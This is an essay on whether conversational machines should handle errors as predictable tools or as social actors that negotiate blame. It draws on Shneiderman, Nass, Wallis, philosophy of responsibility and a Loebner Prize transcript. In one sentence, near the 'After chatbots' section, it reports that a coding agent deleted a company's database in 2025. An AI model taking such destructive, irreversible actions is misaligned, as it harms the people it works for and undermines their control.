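# Tool or social actor: how conversational machines should handle errors and blame

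## Two views of a machine that talks, and what blame means

Conversational machines are computer systems that people use by speaking or typing ordinary language, such as telephone booking lines, voice assistants like Siri, customer-service chatbots and, more recently, agents that write software on request. All of them make mistakes, and their designers have to decide what should happen when they do. Researchers have defended two broad answers. On the tool view, users should see the machine as an instrument they control, which behaves predictably and whose effects they can see and reverse. On the social-actor view, a machine that uses language should take part in the social side of conversation, which includes settling who is at fault.

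To illustrate the difference, suppose a caller asks a restaurant's automated booking line for a table on Tuesday at seven. The speech recogniser, which turns sound into words, returns "Thursday", and the line books the table for Thursday.

A designer who holds the tool view would make the date hard to miss. The line sends a card to the caller's phone with "Thursday, 19:00, two people" in large type and two buttons, one to confirm and one to change the day. The booking is made only when the caller confirms, and an undo button can cancel it afterwards. If the day is wrong, the caller changes it and nobody apologises. A caller who confirms without reading the card will turn up two days early and will probably blame herself.

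A designer who holds the social-actor view would have the machine handle the error in conversation. The machine mentions a table on Thursday and asks how many people are coming. The caller objects that she said Tuesday, and the machine apologises for mishearing and offers Tuesday instead. But if the restaurant closes on Tuesdays, the machine can explain that this is why it took her to mean Thursday, and then she has something to concede. By the end they have settled on a date and more or less agreed whose mistake it was.

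The tool view comes from human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use computers, and its best-known advocate is the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman. The model for this view is direct manipulation, in which users act on visible objects and can immediately see and undo the result. The social-actor view owes more to conversation analysis, the close study of recorded talk and what speakers do with it. Peter Wallis (2021) took this approach in *Introducing the Talk Markup Language (TalkML)*, building a telephone system that explains its purpose and eventually hangs up on an uncooperative caller.

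Wallis grants that the tool view has an advantage, because people think it unjustified to blame a tool for their own mistakes and so feel they ought to learn to use it better, perhaps by reading the manual. But he objects that the tool is sometimes broken. Language between people, he writes, is "a means of negotiating blame rather than just blaming the user", and a machine that could join the negotiation could also negotiate the limits of what it can talk about. This is a little unfair to good tool design, since an undo button lets people reverse a mistake without blaming anyone. Still, a card with a date on it gives the caller no way to say that the line misheard her.

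Wallis also admits that his approach needs the caller to go along with the pretence that she is talking to a person. He thinks people do this naturally, a view he bases on a body of experiments from the 1990s.

### Three claims in one phrase

"Social actor" can mean that people respond socially to machines, which is a claim about users. It can mean that machines should follow social conventions, which is advice to designers. Or it can mean that a machine can bear blame, which is a claim about responsibility. Writers easily confuse these meanings, but a designer could accept the claim about users and still build plain tools, reasoning that users' social responses mislead them.

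The claim about users comes mainly from Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford. In a 1992 seminar talk, *Computers Are Social Actors*, Nass said that even people with plenty of computer experience could be induced to apply social rules when judging a computer's performance. He published the finding with Jonathan Steuer and Ellen Tauber in 1994, and it is still called "computers are social actors". Reeves and Nass extended it to television and other media in *The Media Equation* (1996), drawing on 35 studies.

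The Stanford group's prototype experiment was on politeness. If a teacher asks you how good her lesson was, you will probably be kinder than if a stranger asks. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) describes how the group tested this on machines. A computer presented each participant with 20 facts about American culture, set a 12-question test, marked it and praised its own teaching. Everyone got the same facts and a mark of eight out of twelve, whatever they had answered. The program had no face or voice and called itself "this computer", never "I". Participants then rated the session on 21 adjectives such as "helpful" and "friendly", some on the machine that had taught them and some on an identical machine in another room. The average rating was 5.6 out of 10 on the teaching machine and 4.5 on the other.

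Reeves and Nass concluded that people respond socially to media even while believing it unreasonable to do so. They attributed this to evolution, since for nearly all of human history anything that behaved socially was a person. They recognized that this conflicts with the obvious intuition that media are tools. People can act on that intuition, they wrote, but only with an effort that tends to lapse when they are tired or busy.

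The groups in the politeness experiment had ten people each, which is very few for so large a claim. Heyselaar repeated it in 2022 with 132 participants at Radboud University in the Netherlands, following the original script closely, and both groups gave an average rating of 5.7. She suspects that the effect occurs with new technology and fades as people get used to it. Another possible explanation, she says, is that people now assume all computers share data and so were polite in both rooms. Her results don't rule this out, because both averages are close to the original "polite" score and well above the original 4.5, though comparing raw ratings across thirty years and two countries is unreliable.

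Whether the effect holds for chatbots is a separate question. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) still takes it as a starting point, and notes that users judge polite systems more trustworthy. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (LLMs are the large language models behind current chatbots) cites the failed replication but expects the effect to survive, because chatbots are still new and give stronger social cues than a desktop computer could. This is a reasonable expectation, but not a result. The evidence from robots is less supportive. In the experiments of *One size fits all?*, people treated robots less considerately than they treated other people, even after the researchers adapted the task to robots. So people probably respond socially to many talking machines, though not to every machine in every decade, and less fully than they respond to each other.

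The advice to designers needs a further argument. Reeves and Nass argued that people are already experts in social life but must learn the often arbitrary rules for using a tool, so a machine that follows social rules needs no instructions. According to *Computers as social actors*, an overview of the Stanford work, others have argued that users will treat software socially whether or not anyone plans for it, so designers must plan for it. Fischer, in *Why Collaborative Robots Must Be Social (and even Emotional) Actors*, makes a stronger case for robots that share people's social spaces.

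Even if people inevitably respond to talking machines as social actors, it doesn't follow that designers should encourage this response. Drivers reliably speed up on wide, straight roads, and engineers who know this sometimes narrow the road. Similarly, a designer who knows that callers will assume a friendly voice understands them might choose a less friendly voice.

Neither claim gets anyone to the third, that a machine can bear blame, and that one depends on what blame is.

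### Causing, being blamed, answering, paying

Suppose nobody catches the booking error. The caller arrives on Tuesday with her parents and finds the restaurant full. On Thursday the restaurant charges her card for not showing up.

The speech recogniser caused this, in the sense that a different output would have prevented it. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this causal responsibility and distinguished it from role responsibility (the duties of a job), liability responsibility (who pays for a harm) and capacity responsibility (the ability to understand what the rules require and to act on it). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* uses these distinctions as its framework. Something can cause harm without being at fault, as a loose roof tile does when it injures someone.

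Blame adds the judgement that someone was at fault. The philosopher Joel Feinberg gave three conditions for fault in harm cases: the act caused the harm, the act made harm inappropriately likely through intention or negligence, and the harm was of the kind the act made likely. The recogniser meets the causal condition, but the negligence may be that of a designer who left out a confirmation step or a manager who bought a cheap system and never tested it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum observed that in computing, the person who was careless is rarely the person whose action set off the harm.

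Having to answer for something is different again. It means owing an explanation and being able to give one. On one view, answerability rests on the capacity to grasp the considerations that bear on an action and the capacity to direct one's own behaviour. *Responsibility without consciousness* (Lacey, 2015) traces this view to Hart, and back to Aristotle. On this view, a booking line that plays a recording saying "sorry, I misheard you" answers for nothing unless it has both capacities, and a 2005-style telephone system plainly doesn't. Large language models make the question harder, since they can produce relevant reasons at length. Merel Noorman's later Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry of the same title, *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), also lists the ability to choose freely as a condition, and philosophers disagree about what that takes even in people.

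Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm, in this case with a refund. It often follows fault, but under strict liability the seller of a product must pay even if no one proves carelessness. Nissenbaum recommended keeping accountability separate from the duty to compensate, because a company can pay promptly and never find out what went wrong.

These distinctions matter more when the harm is worse than a lost dinner. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, gave six patients massive overdoses and contributed to three deaths. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner investigated and traced the overdoses to software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and weak follow-up of accident reports. They found it hard to blame any single person, a difficulty philosophers call the problem of many hands. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that as people lose direct control over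 what computers do, it becomes less reasonable to hold them responsible, leaving what he called a responsibility gap.

People may be tempted to fill the gap by blaming a machine that talks. The writer Christopher Miller, whom *Social Computing* cites, observed that people who hit their thumbs with a hammer blame themselves, but may blame a computer for errors they began. The older Stanford entry gives three reasons: the computer is usually the nearest cause, people credit it with intentions, and it often does a job whose previous holder could be blamed. Once everyone has blamed the computer, they tend to stop looking for human causes. Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn therefore recommended direct manipulation on moral grounds. If users act on files and objects themselves, with no apparent agent in between, they lose the illusion that the computer is responsible. Experimenters have since tested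 whether a humanlike machine draws blame away from people.

Wallis's proposal does not strictly require a machine that can be blamed. The booking line could help settle who was at fault by stating what it heard and when, much as a recording of the call would. The fault would still lie with the caller, the designer or the restaurant.

### Errors a system can notice

All of this assumes that somebody notices the error. Hirst, McRoy and colleagues (1994), in *Repairing conversational misunderstandings and non-understandings*, distinguished two ways a listener can fail. In non-understanding, the listener finds no interpretation, or can't choose between several, and knows it. In misunderstanding, the listener has a wrong interpretation that she believes is complete and correct, so at first she doesn't know there is a problem.

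The difference matters in software because an error routine needs an event to start it. VoiceXML, a standard language for scripting telephone systems, provides two such events. A no-match occurs when the caller's words fit none of the phrases the system accepts at that point, and a no-input occurs when the caller says nothing. If the recogniser had returned "banana", the booking line would have registered a no-match and could have asked again. "Thursday" is a valid answer to "Which day?", so it triggers neither event, and the line stores it and moves on to the number of guests.

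Bohus and Rudnicky (2005), in *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That!*, measured how often each kind of failure happens. They had 46 people book conference rooms by telephone through RoomLine, a system at Carnegie Mellon University, and collected 8,278 caller turns. RoomLine failed to interpret 17.0 per cent of the turns and misinterpreted 13.5 per cent. About 44 per cent of the failures were therefore misinterpretations, which give the system no sign that anything is wrong. For callers who were not native speakers of English, the rates were 25.2 and 22.5 per cent. Speech recognition has improved a great deal since 2005, so these rates should not be expected today, but the errors that remain still look the same as correct results.

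Designers have two partial remedies. A recogniser can attach a confidence score to each result, and the system can ask again when the score is low, though a mistake with a high score will still get through. The system can also confirm what it heard, either by asking outright whether the caller said Thursday or by including the day in its next question and waiting to see if she objects. Both versions of the restaurant line relied on confirmation, one on a screen and the other in speech, and both left it to the caller to spot the mistake.

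RoomLine's callers did notice some of its errors. A few told the system "You got the wrong day!" or "go back!", but it had no function for handling an objection or undoing a step. Bohus and Rudnicky therefore listed these turns among the sources of further understanding errors.

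## Shneiderman's case for computers as predictable tools

Ben Shneiderman, who ran the Human-Computer Interaction Laboratory at the University of Maryland, has spent much of his career on giving users a way to go back, which RoomLine lacked. His version of the tool view began with people who liked their computers.

### Direct manipulation

Many office programs of the early 1980s made people type commands from memory and rejected any command with a misplaced comma. A few programs delighted their users instead, and in his August 1983 article *Direct Manipulation*, Shneiderman tried to work out why. He looked at full-screen text editors, the spreadsheet VisiCalc, video games, and systems for drawing circuits and car bodies, and found that they all used direct manipulation.

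Driving was Shneiderman's favourite example. To go left, a driver turns the wheel left, watches the road and corrects as she goes. He asked readers to imagine typing LEFT 30 DEGREES instead, and then typing another command to check the car's position. Older text editors worked roughly like that. They showed one line at a time, and a writer who deleted a word had to ask to see the result. In a full-screen editor, the word disappeared and the text closed up. He cited a study that found work took half as long in full-screen editors.

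He reduced the style to four principles:

- The screen continuously shows the object the user cares about.
- Users move and select things, or press labelled buttons, instead of typing complex syntax.
- Each operation is quick, small and reversible, and the user sees its effect at once.
- Novices can start with a few commands and add more as they gain experience.

He explains why this works by distinguishing two kinds of knowledge. A writer knows what it means to move a sentence, and that knowledge applies in any program. She also has to know which key moves it, and the choice of key is arbitrary. Shneiderman complained that "K" kept a file in one of his editors and killed it in another. People learn such details by rote and soon forget them, so a good interface should require people to learn very few. Reeves and Nass later used the same complaint to argue for social machines. Shneiderman's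 solution was to have people point at things and move them, which they also already know how to do.

Direct manipulation makes errors easy to reverse. A player who steers her spaceship too far left steers it back to the right. Someone who opens the wrong office on a map-like display of company records backs out and tries another, and "no stigma is attached to the error". Shneiderman concluded that such systems rarely need error messages. Blame hardly comes up, since the user has usually reversed the mistake before anyone else knows about it. He also saw little value in praise from machines. Users may find a message like "You're doing great!" an annoyance and a deception, he wrote, and would rather look at their score and judge for themselves.

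Shneiderman admitted that the approach had limits. In several studies, programmers who worked from a detailed flowchart did no better than those who had only the code. A picture can take as long to learn as a word, and it can mislead people about what the program allows. Jakob Nielsen, a usability researcher, was more critical in *A Layered Interaction Analysis of Direct Manipulation*. He wrote that errors are common in these systems and the error messages are poor, perhaps because designers believed the claim that there would be no errors. His example was the Macintosh message "An Application could not be found for this Document", which uses computer jargon and doesn't tell the user what to do. He had often watched people get stuck on it, including one with a year's experience of the machine.

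### Messages that do not scold

Shneiderman studied bad error messages before he wrote about doing without them. Computers of the time produced messages that were imprecise ("SYNTAX ERROR"), hostile ("FATAL ERROR, RUN ABORTED") or cryptic ("IEH291H"). In *Human factors studies with system message styles*, Shneiderman (1981) reported five studies of rewording such messages, using mistakes in text-editor commands and in COBOL, a business programming language. The results favoured messages that were more specific and more positive in tone. He later advised designers to state what happened in words the user understands, stay positive and suggest what to do next.

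That gives a tool designer three ways to deal with errors, which the restaurant line can illustrate. If the restaurant closes on Tuesdays, the card on the caller's phone can offer only the other days. If she picks the wrong day, she can undo the choice. If the booking still fails, a message can show that seven o'clock is full and eight is free.

Designers who accept all this still disagree about apologies. Google advises writers of error messages to prefer "Enter a name" to "You didn't enter a name", and to avoid "sorry" and "please". Userfocus, a usability consultancy, wants the system to behave like a polite butler ("Oh no sir… that was my mistake") and tells designers to avoid the phrase "user error" at all costs. Google's advice is closer to Shneiderman's, because the message helps the user without assigning fault to anyone. A system that behaves like the butler takes the blame even for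 the user's own mistakes. This spares her feelings but gives her a false account of what went wrong, so she may make the same mistake again.

### Four objections to "intelligent"

By the early 1990s Shneiderman was arguing against the idea that computers should be intelligent partners. In a January 1993 column for *IEEE Software*, he wrote that people who can predict and control an interface have a clear mental model of what is possible and what each action will do. They can repeat a sequence of actions that worked, recover easily from errors, and alter the interface to suit their needs. Intelligent machines offer less of all this, he wrote, because users often don't know what the machine will do next.

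Shneiderman had four reasons for not calling computers "intelligent" at all, one of which was that the word limits designers' imagination. Somebody who sets out to build a butler will at best end up with a butler, while hypertext and information visualization let people do things that nobody could do before. His best example came much later, in *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from his book *Human-Centered AI*. It describes a team whose rescue robot interpreted its video images and sent the operators text messages about what it was "seeing". They would have learned more, and faster, from the video itself.

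Shneiderman also argued that users want predictability and control for their own sake. He cited usability studies at Maryland in which users wanted to feel mastery and competence, and he thought most people would rather end the day feeling they had accomplished something than feeling that a machine had magically done the job. This is probably true of work people care about, but less obviously true of chores such as filing expenses.

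Shneiderman also had a philosophical objection. He wrote that computers have "no more intelligence than a wooden pencil" and that people who confuse how they treat machines with how they treat people may end up treating people like machines. The pencil comparison is less convincing now that models can hold a conversation, write a working program and find mistakes in it. But the worry about how people treat each other doesn't depend on that comparison, since someone who gets used to barking orders at a capable machine might still start speaking to people the same way.

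Shneiderman's remaining objection matters most for blame. He argued that if designers convince users that computers are intelligent, users will feel less responsible for failures. He collected newspaper headlines that he thought absolved human operators. One was "Victims of Computer Error Go Hungry", which leaves out whoever was supposed to feed those people. Another, "Computers That 'Hear' Taking Jobs", is not about an error, but it describes computers as taking jobs, although employers would have made any job cuts.

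The headlines show that journalists wrote as if computers acted alone, but not that the word "intelligent" was the cause. The computers in the first headline may well have been ordinary ones. *Human Values and the Future of Technology*, a conference address (Shneiderman, 1990), had given a different explanation, that complex and confusing systems let users and designers blame the machine and that better designs would lead both to accept responsibility and credit. The two explanations call for different remedies. If confusion causes the problem, a talking machine that makes its workings clear might be harmless, and a confusing spreadsheet with no personality might be worse. But even a very clear chatbot will have the problem if the cause is that people think of the machine as a mind. Experimenters have been testing this second explanation since 1982.

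### A good machine or a bad person

Shneiderman never expected much from speech. In 1993 he observed that talking cars and vending machines had not caught on, and he reported studies suggesting that speaking interferes with short-term memory more than using a mouse does. So it was left to others to apply the tool view to voice systems. The best known is Bruce Balentine, a designer of telephone systems who published *It's Better to Be a Good Machine Than a Bad Person* in 2007. Its subtitle places speech recognition "at the Twilight of the Jetsonian Age", a reference to the space-age cartoon family with a robot maid. According to *Why consumers won't use speech telephony systems* (2007), a blog post by an admirer in the business, Balentine used "Jetsonian thinking" to mean a naive belief that technology will solve all business problems.

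Balentine's main objection in the 2000s was to personas, the characters that voice systems present to callers, sometimes with names and invented life stories. In *Revisiting the ROI of Speech*, a Speech Technology interview with five designers, he accepted that callers start to imagine a person as soon as a machine speaks and they answer, but he saw no reason to design that person. Personas "make no contribution to usability", he said, and are worth having only for marketing. He made fun of biographies in which the character's hobbies were slalom skiing and dog breeding, since a telephone system does too few things for any caller to notice such details. He preferred to get the turn-taking and confirmations right and let whatever character there was emerge.

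Melissa Dougherty and Wally Brill, on the same panel, had figures in favour of personas. They gave the mobile company Cellular One personas that matched its brand, and bill payments through the speech system rose by 10 per cent, while payments through human staff fell by 21 per cent. But they redesigned the system at the same time, so the personas may not have caused either change. Another panellist, Blade Kotelly, pointed out that a fair test would change only the persona, and that companies rarely pay for one. Balentine said he had seen no data in favour of Julie, the persona of the American railway Amtrak, but he didn't produce a controlled comparison either.

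He also did not want machines to be rude. In *The Creepiness Factor*, published in Speech Technology, Moshe Yudkowsky reports Balentine's finding that callers like a brisk dialogue with normal verbal courtesies and dislike one that tries to be their best friend. As an example of going too far, Yudkowsky describes a system that told people who ordered a pair of boots that its nephews really liked those boots.

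Courtesies, turn-taking and confirmation all come from conversation, so Balentine's good machine is less of a pure tool than his book's title suggests. This is hard to avoid on the telephone. The first principle of direct manipulation is that users can always see the object they are working on, but a caller has to hear what the booking line has stored. Roger Moore's *A 'Canny' Approach to Spoken Language Interfaces* (2019), which cites Balentine's book, proposes a more general rule that a device's looks, voice, behaviour and mental abilities should match. By that rule, a booking line that understands forty phrases shouldn't sound as if it understands everything.

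### The debate with Pattie Maes

Meanwhile, a different challenge came from people who thought users had too much to do. Pattie Maes, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Media Laboratory, built software agents, programs that learn what users like and act for them without waiting for instructions. She debated Shneiderman at two conferences in early 1997, and *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from the debates.

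Maes argued that direct manipulation suited a world that was disappearing. Twenty years earlier a computer held only what its user had put there. By 1997 people were using computers to browse the World Wide Web, which changed constantly and had been organised by nobody, and most of the new users had no training. No screen with sliders could show all of it. People with too much to do delegate, and she expected them to delegate to software. In her group's Kasbah system, a user could tell an agent to sell a U2 album, ask for $12 at first, go no lower than $9 and hold out until near the end of two months. The agent then haggled with buyers or their agents.

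She also had a good answer to the argument about accomplishment. Even if her car came with a perfect interface for repairing the engine, she said, she wouldn't repair it. She would lose the chance to learn about cars, but she would rather learn about other things.

Shneiderman and Maes agreed on more than the title of their debate suggests. Maes said that agents needed no face and usually no natural language, that they complemented direct manipulation, and that users had to understand them and be able to bypass them. Shneiderman was delighted and said he preferred this new Pattie Maes to the old one. In return, he conceded "half a point", accepting that adaptive software could work out of sight, much as a car engine adjusts to the temperature without changing what the accelerator pedal does.

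Shneiderman and Maes continued to disagree about responsibility. Shneiderman said that talk of "intelligent, autonomous agents" undermined human responsibility, and that either programmers or operators cause computer failures. Maes replied that people should take responsibility for their agents, because an agent is software running on their behalf, and that she didn't see why the problem was specific to agents. She seems right about who should answer for a bad sale, at least in a case like Kasbah, where the seller has set the lowest price herself. But Shneiderman was also predicting how users would feel, and Maes's reply doesn't address the possibility that people won't feel responsible even when they are.

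Maes also limited her argument to tasks where mistakes do little harm. Asked about cockpits and medical systems, she said she had deliberately chosen tasks like suggesting web pages, where a mistake might mean a boring page, because she thought it would be very hard to build agents that were always right. Shneiderman answered that people can't solve problems in an emergency and can only do what they have rehearsed, so operators will switch off an automatic system they can't predict.

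An audience member cited the Stanford research and predicted that once a computer talks, nobody can stop people from treating it as a person. Shneiderman replied by discussing memory load and pointing. He gave a reason not to build talking computers, but he didn't address the problem for people who had to build them.

### When the tool is broken

Wallis's objection about broken tools assumes that the tool view leaves the user at fault. An episode from the 1997 debate suggests that Shneiderman didn't put all the blame on the user. Maes had suggested that his autofocus camera was a sort of agent. While they argued about this, a colleague was taking photographs with the camera, and nearly all of them were useless because it had focused on the poster behind the speakers. In a note printed beside the debate, Shneiderman accepted some of the blame for not explaining the camera, and thought that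 the photographer might share it, as might the manufacturer, for a design that gave poor feedback. This is the kind of blame negotiation Wallis wants, except that the camera takes no part in it.

Donald Norman, a psychologist and well-known writer on design, goes further in the user's defence. In *The Design of Everyday Things* he argues that most of what people call human error is really design error, and a chapter in the 2013 edition is titled "Human Error? No, Bad Design". He thinks that if many people make the same mistake with a machine, the designer should have expected it. By 2013 the idea had spread well beyond design schools. *Error Messages*, an article in an American codebreakers' journal, cites Norman's earlier work with Clayton Lewis on designing for error and argues that designers could avoid many of the problems by thinking about people who aren't computer specialists.

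Norman answers the charge that the tool view always blames the user, but his answer mostly helps designers later, when they study what went wrong. It doesn't help the caller at the moment her table is booked for Thursday, and the card on her phone still gives her no way to object. A tool designer could fix this with a button marked "That's not what I said" that stores the recording and sends it to the people who run the line.

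Norman also comes close to Wallis when he proposes dropping the term "human error" and speaking of failed communication, because when two people fail to understand each other, neither usually calls it an error. One asks, the other explains, and they carry on. He wonders why people and machines couldn't work together this way.

### After chatbots

Shneiderman's forecast about language is the part of his case that has clearly failed. In 1993 he called natural-language interaction clumsy and slow compared with direct manipulation, and pointed out that Lotus HAL, which took typed English requests for a spreadsheet, had vanished from the market. He was right about the products of the time. In 1997 he still said that the social interface was not the future of computing. Hundreds of millions of people now type or speak ordinary sentences to chatbots every week to write letters, search for information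 and build software. It is still easier to drag a picture a little to the left than to describe where it should go, but for many tasks people now prefer to make a request in words.

In *Direct manipulation*, part of a retrospective on the Xerox Star office computer, the designers Johnson and Roberts observed that direct manipulation encourages users to think of the computer as a set of tools, while natural language encourages them to think of it as an assistant. They were curious to see which way users would prefer.

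Three of the four qualities from 1993 are now hard to provide. Users of a chatbot have only a rough idea of what it can do, and they often find out by trying. The same request can produce a different answer the next day, so they can't count on repeating what worked. Whether they can recover from an error depends on the task. A user can throw away a bad paragraph but can't unsend an email, and undo exists only where somebody has built it, as became clear in 2025 when a coding agent deleted a company's database. The fourth quality, an interface that users can alter, has become easier to provide because they can tell the machine to be briefer or to stop using bullet points.

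Shneiderman's argument about responsibility doesn't depend on the forecast that talking machines would fail. If they work well, more people will use them for more important things, and any tendency to let the machine take the blame will matter more. But the success of chatbots weakens his remedy. He said in 1997 that a visual interface gives users control, and that they can therefore be responsible for their decisions. By the same reasoning, users who can't predict or control what a machine does are less responsible when it goes wrong. Telling them that it is only a tool would then be unfair, and more of the responsibility shifts to the companies that build and sell it. Maes's rule that people answer for their agents has the same problem once the agents take on work where mistakes are serious.

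Shneiderman has kept to his position. He now uses the name "Nass's fallacy" for the inference that because people respond socially to computers, designers should build social or humanlike robots. He says Nass's group never considered whether another design would perform better, and he likes to quote a later paper in which Nass and Victoria Groom wrote, "Simply put, robots fail as teammates." He insists that computers are never morally or legally liable or accountable. He cites as good practice the US Air Force's decision to call its drones remotely piloted vehicles instead of unmanned ones, to make clear who was responsible. The new name works because the drones do have pilots. A chatbot has no equivalent, so a similar name wouldn't clarify who is responsible for what it writes.

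The fallacy is real, but spotting it doesn't settle whether a social design or a plain one handles errors better. Shneiderman cites challenges that the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues listed for making machines work as teammates, such as enabling them to negotiate with people about goals. He takes these challenges as a reason to give up on machine teammates, though Wallis could treat them as problems to solve.

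Users also disagree about whether software should seem human. Some participants in *Computers as Bad Social Actors* (2023) disliked flattery from software because nobody was behind it. "It's empty, it's a machine," one said, and another wanted "straight answers and simple choices". But in *Dehumanizing Machines* (2025), where participants edited text to make it less humanlike, some said they found humanlike text friendlier and easier to relate to. Others worried that it could "blur the lines of reality", and a few didn't care as long as they got an answer.

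The most prominent recent ally of the tool view is Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, which sells a chatbot. In his August 2025 essay *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*, he argued that developers would soon be able to build systems that seem conscious but are not, and that many people would believe they were conscious and start to campaign for their rights. He wanted developers to leave out the features that create this impression and make AI that presents itself only as AI. Suleyman worries that people will feel too much responsibility towards the machine, whereas Shneiderman feared they would feel too little for what it did. Suleyman also accepts machines that talk, so he would rule out only some kinds of conversation.

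The word "I" is one place to draw the line. In his 1990 address Shneiderman joked that "UI", for user interface, should put the focus on "you" and "I", both of them people. A chatbot that writes "I'm sorry, I misheard you" uses "I" for a machine. Removing the word might change less than critics hope, because people in the Stanford politeness experiment were polite to a computer that called itself "this computer". For blame, it matters more whether a message makes clear who did what. "Your booking has been changed" doesn't include this information, whereas "The recogniser heard Thursday, and the restaurant's system booked it" gives the caller something to complain about without using "I".

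## A chatbot conversation that broke down, and how speakers hold each other to account

Wallis's case for letting a machine argue about blame rests partly on a conversation from the Loebner Prize, an annual contest that Hugh Loebner began sponsoring in 1991. Judges typed messages to several terminals, some connected to people and some to programs, and rated how human each one seemed. In the conversation Wallis chose, a program greets a judge, and a few messages later the judge is swearing at it.

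The transcript most likely shows HeX, which Jason Hutchens wrote for the 1996 contest, though Wallis doesn't name the program. Wallis says the program won in 1997, while Wallis and Edmonds (2019), in *How Language Works & what machines can do about it*, call it the 1995 winner. Both dates are probably wrong. According to Hutchens (1997), in *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating*, the 1995 winner was PC Therapist, which tended to end its replies with questions such as "How does that make you feel?" The program in the transcript never does that. Hutchens entered a different program in 1997 and came second. Arthur (1996), in *A-Z of the digital world*, reported that HeX, which pretended to be Australian, won in April 1996. Hutchens's sample conversation with HeX also opens with "G'day mate", as the judge's does, though a greeting isn't proof.

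If so, Hutchens's description helps to explain the replies. He wrote HeX in a month to show that the contest was futile. It searched each sentence of the judge's message for keywords and gave a ready-made reply if it had one. If not, it tried other tricks, such as turning the judge's own words into a vague remark. As one of its last resorts, Hutchens had it accuse the judge of something like bad grammar.

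### What can happen to a remark

Wallis explains the breakdown using the linguist Paul Seedhouse's summary of fifty years of conversation analysis. On this account, people can treat a remark in one of three ways. Most remarks are "seen but unnoticed". One person says hello and the other says hello back, or one asks a question and the other answers, and neither thinks about it. Analysts call such a pair of remarks an adjacency pair.

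When a remark isn't what the listener expected, she looks for a reason the speaker might have said it. If she finds one, she has "accounted for" the remark and the conversation continues. If she can't, the speaker risks sanction, ranging from a reluctance to go on talking to open abuse.

Wallis illustrates accounting for a remark with a customer in a corner shop who asks, "Do you sell stamps?" The shopkeeper says, "First class or second class?" The reply doesn't answer the question, but it makes sense if the shop sells stamps and the shopkeeper wants to know which kind to fetch. The customer fills in the missing step, and nobody is at fault. The example fits the category of accounting a little awkwardly because, as Wallis says, people often don't notice that anything was missing.

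In his other, more painful example, a patient asks whether a treatment will affect his chances of having children, phrasing the question so that "no" is the expected answer. The doctor says nothing for 3.2 seconds. "It will?" the patient asks, and the doctor says, "I'm afraid so." The doctor has broken a rule by not answering, and the patient could have taken this as rudeness or asked whether the doctor had heard him. Instead he assumes the doctor has a reason for keeping quiet and works out what it must be, so the doctor only has to confirm the bad news. A telephone system would have treated the same silence only as a no-input.

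People work hard to make sense of what others say. Wallis borrows an example from the linguists Suzanne Eggins and Diana Slade, in which one person asks what is floating in the wine and the other replies that there aren't any other solutions. Most readers will eventually picture a stubborn cork that somebody has pushed into the bottle. Sometimes the speaker is expected to explain in advance. You can ask a friend at a bar for 50p without giving a reason, but if you want £500, you are expected to start with one.

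Accounting for a remark, in this sense, only means finding a reason for it. Listeners who can't find one, or who find a bad one, blame the speaker and feel entitled to penalise them. Wallis thinks onlookers usually agree with the listener. He expects readers of the Loebner transcript to feel that the judge was "within her rights", and he counts this reaction as evidence because readers know the rules of conversation as well as the judge does. The evidence applies only among people who share those rules. Wallis notes that in some cultures it is perfectly polite to ask for the £500 outright, and just as polite to say no.

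### The conversation, turn by turn

The program opens with "G'day mate". The judge returns the greeting and asks how it's going. Up to this point every remark passes unnoticed. Instead of answering, the program says that its mother, who was "a bit nuts", once called "How is it going" a mystery. The judge types "Uh-huh". She could have pointed out that this was no answer, but it can be heard as a joke, and she lets it go.

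The next message is "Are you still learning to speak, my friend?" Wallis reads this as the program behaving as if it couldn't account for "Uh-huh". The question blames the judge by implying that they can't talk properly. If the program was HeX, this looks like the accusation that Hutchens had kept in reserve. In that case, the program blamed the judge because it had no better reply.

She responds as people generally do to a complaint, and between two people her response would have settled the matter. She denies the charge ("NO, no") and explains that the anecdote took her a bit by surprise. This gently shifts some of the responsibility back to the program, since the anecdote wasn't hers. She then starts again by asking how the program's morning was.

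The program replies, "Oh well, that's a pity!" Wallis says the conversation breaks down here, because being asked about your morning is not a pity. He and Edmonds suggest that the program was reacting to the judge's explanation, which she had already moved on from. Hutchens describes a check to stop HeX from repeating itself, but no way of tracking what the two speakers had settled.

The judge asks, "I'm sorry; what's a pity?" She words the question as if she had failed to follow, which gives the program a chance to explain. The program instead replies, "Apologies accepted," treating her polite phrase as an admission of fault and forgiving her for it.

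Rather than argue, the judge writes "I feel compelled to insult you" and adds that they have only been talking for a minute. This warns the program and gives anyone reading a reason for what she is about to do. The program answers that they are "bloody well talking". The judge agrees and offers it some "keywords", the first of which is "shit". Wallis points out that she did this knowing that the world was watching.

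Wallis is most interested in the fact that each side made a remark the other couldn't account for, or acted as if it couldn't. When the program queried the judge's "Uh-huh", she explained herself and the conversation recovered, but when she queried the program's "that's a pity", she got no explanation and the conversation didn't recover. The lesson Wallis draws is about explaining strange remarks rather than avoiding them. People make puzzling remarks too, and get away with it because they can explain them when asked. This is a good argument for building machines that can deal with a challenge, whatever one thinks about blame.

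The swearing is harder to interpret. By offering "keywords", the judge showed that she had worked out roughly how the program chose its replies. She may have been punishing a bad conversational partner, testing how a mechanism would respond, or both. Her job was to find out which terminals were programs. Hutchens reports that Thomas Whalen, another contestant, observed that the judges said things nobody would ordinarily say to a stranger. Wallis says that most of the winning program's conversations were much better than this one. The transcript clearly illustrates Seedhouse's scheme, but we can't infer from it how often people treat machines this way.

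### Using swearing to find failures

Ordinary telephone calls are better evidence. In *Revisiting the DARPA communicator data using conversation analysis* (2008), Wallis studied transcripts from the Communicator project, in which the American military's research agency paid several teams to build telephone systems for booking travel. He reasoned that people swear at computers as a sanction, so a swear word should mark a place where the system didn't behave as it should. He found the swearing and then read backwards to see how the trouble had started, which matters because people put up with a lot before they swear. In the Loebner conversation, for example, the judge swears five messages after "that's a pity".

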